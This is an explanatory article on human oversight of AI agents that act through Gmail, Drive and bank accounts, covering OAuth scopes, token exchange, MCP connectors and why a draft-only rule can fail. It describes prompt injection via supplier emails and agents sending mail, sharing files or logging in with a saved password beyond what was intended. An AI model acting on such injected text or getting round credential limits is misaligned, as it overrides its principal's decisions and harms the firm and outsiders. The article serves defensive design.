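# Keeping a person in control of AI agents that can use email, files and accounts

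## What does it mean for an AI agent to act through a person's accounts?

An AI agent is an AI model running in software that lets it take actions, such as reading mail or changing a file, to complete a task. Many agents now work inside people's existing accounts. The account owner signs in and grants the software some or all of their own rights, an arrangement called delegated access. The agent can then search the owner's mailbox, open their folders and, if the grant allows it, write to other people in the owner's name. The person or organisation the agent acts for is called its principal.

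Organisations that adopt such agents often settle on a drafting-only rule, under which the AI may prepare a message or document but a person must send or publish it. Whether the rule holds depends on more than the agent. In most office software, the person who clicks the button is also the person whose login authorises the result. This is less reliably the case when an agent acts. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different entities.

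### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces text and cannot open a mailbox by itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. When the task needs one of them, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to perform one operation. The surrounding software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then runs again with that result and produces either another tool call or a final answer. One sentence from a user can therefore lead to many actions, each depending on the result of the last.

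The calls an agent makes are short. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the Gmail tool `create_draft` takes the recipients' addresses, a subject, the message body and, for a reply, the ID of the email it answers. Gmail creates the draft in the user's account and returns only the draft's ID.

The conversation a user reads and the calls the software executes are separate outputs. A model can write that it has sent an email when it made no tool call and no email was sent, or it can make the call and never mention it. Surapani and colleagues count as an action any request through which the model causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something. Searching a mailbox is therefore an action, though usually a less consequential one than sending a message.

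Whose computer runs the operation also matters. In the most common arrangement, the developer's own application runs it and can inspect a call before executing it. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers. The application then usually receives the record only after the call is complete, so a check inside the application would come too late.

A connector is software that links an agent to a service such as Gmail and offers it a list of tools. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts it. As MCP's *Architecture* (2026) describes it, the AI application coordinates the model and handles the user's consent, while a separate server for each service offers the tools. Google's *MCP Reference* describes this server as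 a proxy between the service and the application.

### One supplier email, from arrival to reply

An accounts clerk at a small firm has connected an agent to the firm's Gmail and to a shared folder of invoices. The agent reads the mailbox, works in the folder and drafts replies to suppliers, which the clerk has told it to leave for a person to send. One morning a supplier writes to ask why the firm has not paid an invoice. The tool names below come from two Google guides, *Configure the Gmail MCP server* and the matching guide for Google's wider office suite.

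1. The email arrives. The clerk can read it before the agent does, and can decide to answer it without the agent.
2. The clerk asks the agent to deal with the morning's supplier queries. Some agents first propose a plan, which the clerk can edit, approve or reject.
3. The agent calls `search_threads` to find the message and `get_thread` to read it. The supplier's words are now part of the text the model works from. If the application displays the calls as they happen, the clerk can watch them and stop the run.
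4. The agent finds the invoice with `search_files` and reads it with `read_file_content`. Suppose it also marks the invoice as "queried" in a shared spreadsheet. Colleagues see that change straight away. A spreadsheet has no drafts folder, so unless the software pauses before the edit, the clerk can only watch it happen or reverse it later.
5. The agent calls `create_draft`. A reply now sits in the drafts folder and has not left the firm. The clerk can read it against the invoice, change it, delete it or press send. Google gives an example of this kind, in which the user reviews the agent's draft and sends it from Gmail.
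6. The same connector also offers `reply` and `send_message`. If the agent calls one of these instead, the message goes to the supplier unless something holds it back. Google's servers can ask the user to approve a sensitive action such as sending, where the AI application supports the prompt and the policies in force require it. The clerk can then approve or refuse.
7. Afterwards the clerk can read the sent folder and any log of the agent's calls. That may lead to a correction or an apology to the supplier.

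A person sees something different at each of these points. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single call. The plan "reply to the supplier about the unpaid invoice" looks the same whether the agent then fills in the right address or the wrong one. Timing matters as much. The review describes the exchange as "notification rather than control" if the agent has already done something irreversible when it asks.

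### Why mail and documents raise the stakes

A work mailbox holds bank details, prices, disputes and some personal matters, and an agent that can search it for one answer can usually search it for others. Google designed its connector to inherit the user's permissions, so the agent can see whatever company information the user can see, within the access the user has granted.

Email also lets anyone who knows the address put text in front of the model, which receives it in the same conversation as the clerk's instructions. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, the result is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat an inbox as both a place the agent reads from and a source of hostile instructions. Google advises users to avoid having an AI application process email from unverified sources. An accounts clerk will find that advice hard to follow, because much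 of the job is answering people outside the firm.

An agent that acts through a person's accounts also acts in that person's name. A supplier who receives a promise of payment from a clerk's address will take it as the firm's word, whoever or whatever wrote it. People seem to treat sending an email differently from drafting one. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. They trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). All 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part, although most thought the email itself was adequate. The sample is small, and the design cannot separate the effect of an email being irreversible from the effect of another person seeing it.

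### The final actor, and where a person stands

The final actor is whoever takes the step that gives an action its effect. If the agent drafts an email and the clerk presses send, the clerk is the final actor. If the agent calls `send_message` and Gmail delivers the mail, the agent is the final actor, unless the software holds the call until the clerk approves it. In that case the clerk's approval releases the message, so the clerk is the final actor. The final actor can change from one action to the next within a single task. For example, the clerk may personally send every email while the agent is the final actor for every edit in the invoice folder.

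A person's role in an agent's work is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase with several meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation the person is meant to prevent unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. They argue that with agents, these roles now all fall to the user, who is also trying to get work done.

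*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines human control more sharply, by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop, like a gate, when the process cannot produce its result without them, and on the loop, like a switch, when the result comes about by default but they can prevent or change it. For example, if a clerk is at lunch, an agent set to "send when the clerk approves" sends nothing, while one set to "send in ten minutes unless the clerk objects" sends everything, even though the two may look like settings of one feature on a screen.

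A person who only sees a log once the action has taken effect is after the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, also uses the term, for review when an operation is over. Baum and Laux class being after the loop as a delayed form of being on the loop, and note that such a reviewer can alter only the system's future behaviour. The term depends on whether the action has taken effect, not on how much time has passed. A clerk who reviews a week's replies on Friday can still stop them all if none has gone out, but opening the log even thirty seconds after delivery is too late.

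None of these positions guarantees that the person will pay attention. In an example from Baum and Laux, someone who must click "approve" for every decision does so without judging any of them, and so provides no oversight despite being in the loop.

### Four layers: instruction, tools, credential and service

What an agent can do depends on three things besides its instructions, so a clerk who says "the agent can't send anything, I told it not to" has described only the instructions.

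| Layer | What it settles | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the principal has asked the agent to do | "Draft the replies; a person will send them" |
| Tools | Which operations the connector offers the agent | Thirty Gmail tools, among them `create_draft` and `send_message` |
| Credential | Which kinds of operation the agent's access permits | Whatever the clerk granted when signing in |
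| Service | Which calls Gmail will carry out when they arrive | The administrator's policies and any approval prompt |

Everything that follows turns on the gaps between these four layers.

An instruction is text that the model reads along with everything else in the conversation. It affects which tool the model calls, but it can't stop the model from calling a different one. *The Agent Access Model*, by engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says the prompt is where a person expresses intent and "never where you enforce a boundary".

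Removing `send_message` from the list of tools is firmer, because the software can refuse to run a call to a tool it does not offer. Model Context Protocol, the standard behind many connectors, leaves this and many other choices to whoever builds the application. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them automatically. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not prescribe a particular way of asking. An application can therefore meet the protocol's binding requirements whether it asks before every call or never asks.

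The tools an agent can see may not match the actions it has permission to take. Google exposes the same Gmail tools for every supported sign-in method, but whether a call succeeds depends on the access granted and on the approval policies. An agent may therefore see a tool that it cannot use. It may also have a permission without seeing the matching tool. If the clerk's grant covers sending, hiding the send tool does not remove that permission, and any other software that holds the same credential can still use it.

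The credential is an access token, which the service accepts in place of the clerk's password. The token carries coarse permissions, called scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the web's usual system for delegated access, gives the example of a customer who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. It doesn't know the amount or recipient the customer intended, so every transfer the scope allows looks equally legitimate. Permission to send mail likewise covers both a reply to the supplier and an email giving a competitor the firm's price list.

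The service has the last chance to refuse an action. Google lets administrators block actions, and a user's approval does not override the block. But Gmail receives only the call and its token. The clerk's instruction to draft but not send stays in the conversation with the model, so Gmail can check the call only against the token and its own policies.

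## What does an agent hold when it is given access?

The token that Gmail checks comes from OAuth 2.0, the procedure most large online services use to let one company's software work in an account at another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) presents it as a replacement for giving outside applications the account's password. An application had to store the password, and the account's owner could not limit what the application reached or for how long. The owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used the same password. Under OAuth, the application receives its own credential, with limits on what it can reach and for how long.

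### From consent screen to API call

The procedure involves the clerk, the agent's software, Gmail and Google's authorisation server, which checks logins and issues tokens.

1. The clerk chooses "connect Gmail" in the agent's software. This opens a Google page in the clerk's browser and passes along the software's ID and a request for certain scopes, such as reading mail.
2. Google confirms who the clerk is and shows a consent screen. The clerk logs in on Google's own page, so the agent's software never receives the password. Google can grant less than the software requested, but must then report which scopes it granted.
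3. If the clerk agrees, Google sends the browser back to the agent's software with an authorisation code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The software sends the code straight to the authorisation server and receives an access token in return. In Hardt's example the token lasts an hour.
5. The server may add a refresh token, which the software can later exchange for a new access token with the same scopes or fewer. The refresh token goes only to the authorisation server, never to Gmail.
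6. From then on, whenever the model makes a tool call, the software sends Gmail a request (an API call) with the access token attached.

The clerk takes part in only the first two steps. The model usually takes part in none of them and never sees the token. The software around the model adds the credential when it runs a tool call, so that software holds the access and will use it for any call it is built to run.

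When Gmail receives a call, it can check that the token is genuine and unexpired, that its scopes cover the operation, and that the authorisation server issued it for this service. These checks don't show whether the clerk wanted this particular reply sent, or who is presenting the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes a bearer token as one that software can present without further proof that it is entitled to do so. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so a stolen copy works as well as the original.

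### Other ways to lend access

A firm can also connect an agent without tying it to the clerk's login. Microsoft offers delegated permissions, which let an application act for a signed-in user, and application permissions, which let it work with no user present. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, if a user named Tom grants `Files.Read.All` as a delegated permission, the application can read the files Tom can already open. If an administrator grants it as an application permission, the application can read every file in the organisation. Similarly, an application permission to send mail lets the application send as any user in the firm.

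Google's nearest equivalent is the service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. An administrator can let a service account act for all the firm's users through a setting called domain-wide delegation. Google reserves some powers for service accounts with that setting, including control of mail-forwarding rules, according to its *Requesting Minimum Scopes*.

The table below compares these with three less formal arrangements. Services differ in what they log, so the last column gives only the usual pattern.

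| How the firm lends access | Reach | How long it lasts | Name in the service's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated token | What the clerk can reach, within the granted scopes | Often an hour per access token, but renewable until the grant ends | The clerk, often with the application's ID |
| Application permission or service account | Every mailbox or file the permission covers | Until an administrator removes it | The application, or the user it acts as |
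| Shared password | Everything the clerk can do, including changing settings | Until someone changes the password | The clerk |
| Browser already logged in | Everything the clerk can do on every site with an open session | Until the clerk logs out or the session expires | The clerk |
| Separate account for the agent | What people have shared with that account | Until an administrator closes it | The agent |

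A logged-in browser is the easiest kind of access to overlook, because nobody has to approve a consent screen. After a login, a website leaves a small file called a cookie in the browser, which the browser sends back with every request to that site. An agent that controls the browser is therefore logged in as the clerk. No scope limits what it can do, so it can send email as well as read it. If the clerk has also logged in to the firm's bank in another tab, the agent may be able to reach that account too.

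Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) raises the question of how an investigator could tell whether a user or the user's agent had acted. If the agent uses the person's password or browser, the service's log probably can't show which of them acted, and the firm has to rely on whatever the agent's own software recorded. A separate account for the agent makes this much clearer, and it can also let the recipient of an email know who sent it. According to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, one mailbox permission shows the recipient both the actual sender and the person the message is from, while another shows only the person it is from. But if three clerks share one agent account, the log doesn't show which of them asked for the work.

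### Why standing access drifts from its purpose

Permission to read mail applies to whatever is in the mailbox at the time. Suppose the clerk connected the agent in March to answer questions about late payments. The token does not record that purpose, so if a colleague's complaint about pay and a confidential offer to buy the firm have arrived by June, the agent can read those too.

The refresh token keeps the connection open. A scheduled task can use it at night, the software's developer can build a new feature on it, and someone can send a malicious email to try to get the agent to misuse it. The clerk considered none of these uses, but each call would pass all of Gmail's checks. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents can keep working long after the user's first interaction, which makes refresh tokens and gradual requests for permission more important than they were for ordinary applications.

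Google tries to limit this by refusing scopes for features that a developer has not built yet. The rule suits a calendar application with a fixed list of features. It restricts a general-purpose agent less, because users can always think of new tasks for it, which lets the developer justify almost any scope.

Permissions also tend to accumulate. A service may refuse a call because the agent's token lacks a scope. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the agent's software is then meant to request the missing scope together with all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps permissions it needs elsewhere. An agent that once needed to edit a spreadsheet will therefore carry that permission into later tasks unless someone removes it.

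### When one agent hands work to another

The clerk's agent might pass the supplier's query to a second agent that matches invoices to payments. The simplest method is to give the second agent the clerk's token, but this gives it access to the whole mailbox when it needs only the payment records. The services it calls also cannot distinguish between the two agents. Model Context Protocol forbids one version of this shortcut by requiring that a server reject any token issued for a different service and not pass such tokens on.

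Token exchange, published as the standard RFC 8693, offers a better method. The agent's software sends the authorisation server two tokens, a subject token that represents the clerk and an actor token that represents the agent. The server checks both and can issue a new token that covers fewer operations at a single service. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

The new token can identify both the clerk, in a field called `sub` (subject), and the agent, in a field called `act` (actor). The payment service can then log both names and apply rules that depend on both. For instance, it can allow clerks to correct payment records but limit agents acting for them to reading those records.

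Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They contrast it with impersonation, in which the token identifies only the user, so the receiving service has no sign that anyone else is involved. Software that submits no actor token gets impersonation. Even when it submits one, the authorisation server decides whether the new token identifies both parties. A product that supports token exchange may therefore leave no record of which agent acted.

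For a longer chain, the `act` fields nest inside one another, with the current agent outermost. A service deciding whether to allow a call must consider only the user and the current agent, and treat the earlier names as information. If a hostile email misleads the clerk's agent, which then passes the task to a reputable payments agent, the payment service has to judge the request by the user and the reputable payments agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 also has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain from one exchange to the next. The exchange doesn't firmly link the old token to the new one either, so cancelling the old token may leave the new one working.

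### Narrowing what a token allows

Security guidance usually recommends least privilege, which means giving software only the access its task requires. A short lifetime is the simplest way to reduce what a token can do, because a thief has little use for one that expires in a minute. Short lifetimes do much less to restrain the agent, because software with a refresh token can replace each access token as it expires. To limit how long the agent has access, the authorisation server has to withhold the refresh token or invalidate it when the task ends, and the clerk then has to consent again the next day. OAuth leaves that choice open by making refresh tokens optional.

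Per-file access limits which files an agent can use, rather than how long it can use them. Google's `drive` scope lets an application do whatever the clerk can do in Google Drive, including deleting files and sharing them with outsiders. Its `drive.file` scope covers only the files and folders that the clerk opens or creates with the application, for example through a file picker. With the narrower scope, the clerk could give the agent access to the invoice spreadsheet but not the payroll files. However, the agent could not search for an invoice that nobody had opened with it. Google recommends `drive.file` and exempts applications that use it from an extra security assessment, so developers also have a commercial reason to choose it.

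Neither measure limits the content of an action. An ordinary scope can express "read this profile" but not "transfer 45 euros to this merchant", as Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell note in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396). Their standard adds an `authorization_details` field, in which the software describes the access it wants in a structured form. One of their examples allows software to read a folder but write to only one file inside it. That would suit the clerk's agent, which needs to read all the invoices but edit only the spreadsheet that tracks them.

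### A token for one payment

Suppose the supplier is right and the firm owes €840. The clerk asks the agent to prepare the payment, and the firm's bank supports RFC 9396. The agent's software sends the bank's authorisation server a request along these lines:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "840.00"},
  "creditorName": "Northgate Paper",
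  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "[the supplier's account number]"}
}
```

The bank's server must reject a request that contains a type or field it does not recognise. If the request is valid, the server shows the clerk the amount and the payee and asks for consent. Once the clerk agrees, the server issues a token tied to that amount and payee. The bank can set the token to expire within minutes.

The agent's software then calls the payment service, which compares the call with the details the clerk approved. The service allows a payment of €840 to that account but rejects a payment of €8,400, or of €840 to a different account, regardless of why the agent tried it. An ordinary scope could not restrict the amount and recipient this way for the customer in Sharma and colleagues' example, who wanted to send exactly $100 to Bob.

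Some weaknesses remain. The details fix the amount and the payee but not the number of payments, so the bank also has to mark the token as used after the first one. The request travels through the clerk's browser, where someone could alter it, so the software should sign it or send it directly to the bank. The most serious weakness is that the bank enforces whatever the clerk approved, including mistakes. If a fraudster has changed the account number on the invoice and the clerk does not notice, the token will permit a payment to the wrong account.

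The same method could work for sending a single email. The token would name the recipient and contain a digital fingerprint of the text, so any change to the draft would require new consent. But RFC 9396 leaves each service to define such permission types, and none of the Gmail scopes Google lists is limited to a particular recipient.

### A fresh login before a sensitive action

A service can also require the person to have logged in recently, as described in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, the standard RFC 9470 (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023). Say the bank requires a login within the last five minutes, but the clerk logged in at nine and the agent tries to make a payment at three. The payment service refuses the call and returns the error `insufficient_user_authentication` with a maximum login age of 300 seconds. The agent's software sends the clerk to the login page,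 receives a new token that includes the new login time, and repeats the call. The software cannot use a refresh token instead, because renewing a token does not change the login time.

This is good evidence that someone logged in, but weaker evidence that they wanted the payment. The clerk may have logged in without seeing what the agent was about to do, and the agent could make other calls before the five minutes are up. An agent that knows the password might complete the login itself. RFC 9470 lets the service demand a particular login method, and requiring a physical security key that the clerk has to touch would make it much harder for the agent to log in. The fresh login works best together with RFC 9396, because the bank can then show the payment details in the same step. Bertocci and Campbell also warn that using such strict, short-lived tokens for routine calls can lead to frequent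 prompts, and they suggest keeping the older token for those calls.

Some controls work only if the service can identify an agent as an agent. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities, and Microsoft blocks certain high-risk permissions for all of them. If a developer lists a blocked permission among those an agent requires, the system rejects the request. A service can't apply such a rule to an agent that signs in with the clerk's password, because it treats the agent as the clerk.

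### Which of these are standards

OAuth 2.0, token exchange, transaction-specific permission and the fresh-login procedure are all published standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. The IETF publishes them as numbered RFCs and labels them "Proposed Standard", even though they are finished specifications. All four predate the wide use of AI agents. A service can support OAuth 2.0 without the other three, so a firm has to ask its providers about each one.

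Most of the work specifically on agents is in Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless renewed. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to record an agent acting for a user. It would require every token to identify separately the application, the person who gave authority and the actor using it. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let a service tell an application which transaction details are missing from its request. These two drafts and the one by Prasad and colleagues are proposals from individuals that the IETF has not approved as standards.

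In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. The paper recommends established protocols such as OAuth 2.0 for today's agents, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*, and recommends that organisations manage agents' identities from creation to removal, as they do for staff. The harder problems it lists include agents that delegate to other agents and agents that serve several users at once. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued a request for information, which collects comments but sets no requirements. The OpenID Foundation (2026) replied that what developers have implemented does not match what people expect.

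Model Context Protocol, an industry specification outside the IETF, has tightened its access rules quickly. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lists an authorisation framework among the additions of March 2025. The June revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) began to require software to name the server each token is for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another. The November revision added a way for software to request scopes gradually. The July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also requires software to check which authorisation server has replied whenever the reply includes that information.

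Authorisation is optional in the protocol. For connectors that use it, the rules build on OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft. Connectors that run on the user's computer and exchange data with the agent directly are meant to take their credentials from that computer's settings instead.

Larger firms may soon remove the consent screen as well. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) describes an extension that lets an administrator approve a connector once for the whole organisation. The extension is now stable and relies on an IETF draft. Employees get access according to their groups and roles when they first log in, without a separate consent screen for each connector. This gives the firm one central policy and one audit trail, and it prevents staff from connecting a personal account by mistake. But a new clerk could find on the first morning that an agent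 is already connected to the mailbox, with permissions the clerk has never seen.

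## Why can an agent that is only meant to draft still send?

Gmail has long combined drafting and sending in one permission. Google describes the scope `gmail.compose` as "Manage drafts and send emails", so a clerk who connects an agent just to prepare replies will usually have to let it send them too. Only the agent's instructions or the design of its software can then stop it from sending, and either can change without the clerk granting a new permission.

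### One Gmail permission for two steps

A Gmail draft is a container that holds one unsent message. According to Google's *Create and send draft emails*, software cannot edit that message but can replace it, and the draft keeps the same ID when it does. Sending deletes the draft and creates a new message with the label `SENT`.

Suppose the agent has drafted a reply to Northgate Paper, the supplier with the unpaid invoice. Its software has the draft's ID and a token with the `gmail.compose` scope. It can send the reply to everyone in the To, Cc and Bcc fields with one more API call, `users.drafts.send`. Google's *Method* page for this call lists three scopes that permit it: full access to the mailbox, `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose`. The clerk doesn't have to consent again because the token already has `gmail.compose`.

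The fixed ID also creates a problem when the clerk personally presses send. If the clerk reads the draft at ten and sends it at eleven, any software with the token could have replaced the message in between, so the clerk may send text they haven't read.

An agent that only sorts messages can end up with permission to send mail. The scopes that Google's labelling tool accepts include `gmail.modify`, which also covers composing and sending.

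Google's review categories are a poor guide to this risk. Google classes `gmail.compose` as "restricted", its strictest category, and requires a security assessment if the developer stores the data on servers. But it classes `gmail.send`, which only allows an application to send email, as "sensitive", a less strict category. The categories are based on how much of a user's data an application can reach, not on how much harm it could do to people outside the firm.

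Some developers seem to have misread the scopes too. The connector directory Glama lists one connector that is described in its documentation as draft-only. Its only tool creates a draft, and it requests a token with `gmail.compose` and "never gmail.send". But `gmail.compose` already permits sending, so leaving out `gmail.send` achieves little. The model can't read the inbox or send anything through that tool, but this limit no longer holds if the model can also run its own code on the same computer.

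### Does Gmail now have a draft-only permission?

Google may be about to separate permission to draft from permission to send. In September 2026 it listed three scopes for its `create_draft` tool, all of which permit sending. By December it had added `gmail.drafts` and `gmail.drafts.create`. Google says its tool for listing drafts now accepts `gmail.drafts.readonly` and its labelling tool accepts `gmail.messages.modify`. These scopes look like part of a new set that divides mailbox access by type of item and type of operation.

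Google's documentation does not make clear whether an ordinary developer can obtain the new scopes, or whether those scopes exclude sending. They are missing from Google's general scope list of June 2026 and its May list of restricted scopes. In its August setup guide, Google told developers to request `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. All three documents predate the change, as does the April page on sending drafts, so the absence of the new scopes proves little.

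Judging by the names, `gmail.drafts` is probably the broad draft permission, since Google's tools accept it for both creating and listing drafts, and it may also cover sending them. `gmail.drafts.create` is more likely to be a permission that cannot send. A developer could test this in an afternoon by requesting that scope alone, creating a draft addressed to a test account and trying to send it. If the send is blocked, the firm has a credential that enforces its draft-only rule. Until someone has run that test, a firm should assume that any Gmail token able to create a draft can also send it.

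### Microsoft's separate permission for sending

Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Outlook and Microsoft's other office services, already separates permission to draft email from permission to send it. Its `Mail.ReadWrite` permission lets an application create, change and delete email but, according to Microsoft, not send it. Sending requires `Mail.Send`. An agent with only `Mail.ReadWrite` can leave a finished reply in the clerk's drafts folder, but a call to send it will fail.

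Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, publishes a table that matches Google's email permissions with Microsoft's. The narrowest permission for changing or deleting a message is `gmail.modify` at Google and `Mail.ReadWrite` at Microsoft. A firm that switched providers might treat the two as equivalent, but only `gmail.modify` also allows sending.

Separating `Mail.ReadWrite` from `Mail.Send` helps only if the firm withholds `Mail.Send`. A developer can request both on the same consent screen, and a busy clerk may accept both. `Mail.ReadWrite` alone is also a lot of access for a drafting agent, because it lets the agent delete the supplier's complaint or overwrite a draft that the clerk wrote.

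Microsoft's other permissions may not separate drafting from sending as neatly. *Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer*, a public catalogue, lists both `Chat.ReadWrite`, for reading and writing a user's chat messages, and `ChatMessage.Send`, for sending them. Writing a chat message is nearly the same as sending it, so an agent with `Chat.ReadWrite` may be able to post even without `ChatMessage.Send`.

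### How Claude's Gmail connector learned to send

A product limited to drafting can soon gain the ability to send, as Anthropic's Claude did. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* described a tool that could search and read but could not create or modify emails or calendar events. Claude later gained the ability to draft emails and, in August 2026, to send them. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, called the earlier inability to send a notable omission.

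The December 2025 help page does not describe the consent screen, so it does not show what users had permitted when Claude could only read. But as late as September 2026, every scope that Google's `create_draft` tool accepted also permitted sending, so an agent that drafted through that tool already had permission to send. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, confirms that Google's consent screen mentions sending. If a clerk had connected Claude to write drafts, adding a send tool later may have required no new permission from Google.

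The change also altered what an ordinary request means. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Schoon quotes, if a user asks Claude to reply to a thread, "it drafts and sends the response". A clerk who had spent the spring typing "reply to Northgate" and getting a draft would now be asking Claude to send the email.

When Claude first became able to send email, it asked for approval by default before sending, replying or forwarding. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners decided whether members could let Claude take these actions without asking. By late November, Anthropic said the default applied "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve each email can choose Manual mode, or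 set the tool to "Always ask" where that option is available.

The default is a safeguard because the software holds each email until the clerk approves it. But the clerk can change one setting, and the agent can then send email without approval, using the same token as before. An owner who wants to prevent this has to require approval for the whole organisation. That requirement covers only Claude, so if the clerk connects another company's agent to the same mailbox, that company's defaults apply to it.

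### When the missing tool arrives

Google's list of Gmail tools has changed as quickly. Google released a preview of its Gmail server on 22 April 2026, according to the *Gmail API release notes*. In June it listed ten tools, none of which could send email. On 24 November, Thota and Calder (2026) announced in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* that the servers for Gmail and Google's other office services were generally available.

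Two days later, Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, found that the tools for sending, replying and forwarding existed but were open only to Google's partners. Claude could send email through an approved channel. An independent developer's agent could only leave drafts, even if its user had granted the same scopes, because Google didn't let it use the sending tools.

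Google's public Gmail server could not send email at first, but that may not have lasted long. On 27 November, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that Google's documentation now included sending, replying and forwarding. Documentation alone doesn't prove that every developer can use these tools, but a firm that chose the server because it could not send had no assurance that this would remain true. Anthropic's *Gmail* listing warns that, for connectors in general, Anthropic does not control which tools the developer offers and cannot verify that they won't change.

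Google is also trying to stop agents from bypassing its tools. Smith reports that from 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require any tool driven by an AI agent to reach Gmail through Google's servers. An agent's software would then break the terms by calling `users.drafts.send` directly. However, the call will still work at a limited rate, and Google starts with the developer's declaration when it classifies software as an agent. The rule should therefore influence established vendors more than someone with a stolen token. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* describes a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the rule could make agents harder to build.

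### The drafting-only rule at each layer

A firm can place its rule in the instruction, the tools, the credential or the service, and each placement fails in a different way.

The easiest way to restrict an agent to drafting is to type "draft only" as an instruction. But a scheduled task or a colleague's new conversation may start without the instruction the clerk typed. The model can also misread it, or follow a contrary instruction in a supplier's email.

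Removing the send tool protects against these mistakes as long as the agent has no other way to send email. A second connector may include a send tool, and an agent that controls the clerk's browser can click the send button in Gmail. Google attaches hints to its tools to help applications decide when to ask for confirmation, and it marks `create_draft` as neither destructive nor able to reach outside parties. That is accurate for the tool, but the hints don't cover what else the token permits.

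A credential without permission to send email is a much stronger safeguard, because the service refuses any call to send, regardless of why the call was made or which program made it. But the limit applies only to that credential. If the clerk's password is saved in the browser, the agent may be able to get around the limit by logging in as the clerk.

The service can enforce the draft-only rule even when the token permits sending, if it can tell the agent's calls apart from the clerk's. Blocking all sending from the clerk's account would stop the clerk from working. An administrator can instead block the connector's send tool, but this may not cover calls that reach Gmail by another route.

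The table applies this to the reply to Northgate Paper.

| Layer | The firm's rule | How the reply could still go out | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The clerk types "draft the reply; I will send it" | The agent reads "reply to Northgate" as a request to send | A limit outside the model |
| Tools | The connector offers `create_draft` but no send tool | An update adds `send_message`, or the agent uses the browser | A fixed list of tools and no access to a logged-in browser |
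| Credential | The clerk grants `gmail.compose` for drafting | The software calls `users.drafts.send` with the same token | A token that cannot send |
| Service | The administrator blocks the connector's send tool | Other software uses the token to call Gmail directly | A block on every route the agent can use |

### Effects that need no send button

Even a perfect ban on sending email would leave the agent other ways to reach people. In Smith's November inventory, Google's public Gmail server could not send a message, but its Chat server could, and its Calendar server could create events. Several ordinary office actions have effects as soon as the software carries them out:

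- A calendar event can carry a message. If the agent creates a meeting called "Payment of €840 confirmed" and adds the supplier as a guest, the supplier may receive an invitation by email. In Outlook this happens automatically, and the agent needs `Calendars.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`.
- Sharing a file can disclose far more than an email. An agent that gives Northgate access to the invoice folder, when it meant to share one invoice, shows it what every other supplier charges. Google's preview of its Drive tools in May included permissions management, according to Google Workspace's *New* (2026). Smith found sharing missing from the public server in November, but Claude's connector offers it and by default asks first, outside Auto mode.
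- Comments in a shared document can notify people. If the agent writes "@Priya, is this supplier overcharging us?" in a file, Priya may get the comment by email, and anyone else with access to the comments can read it there.
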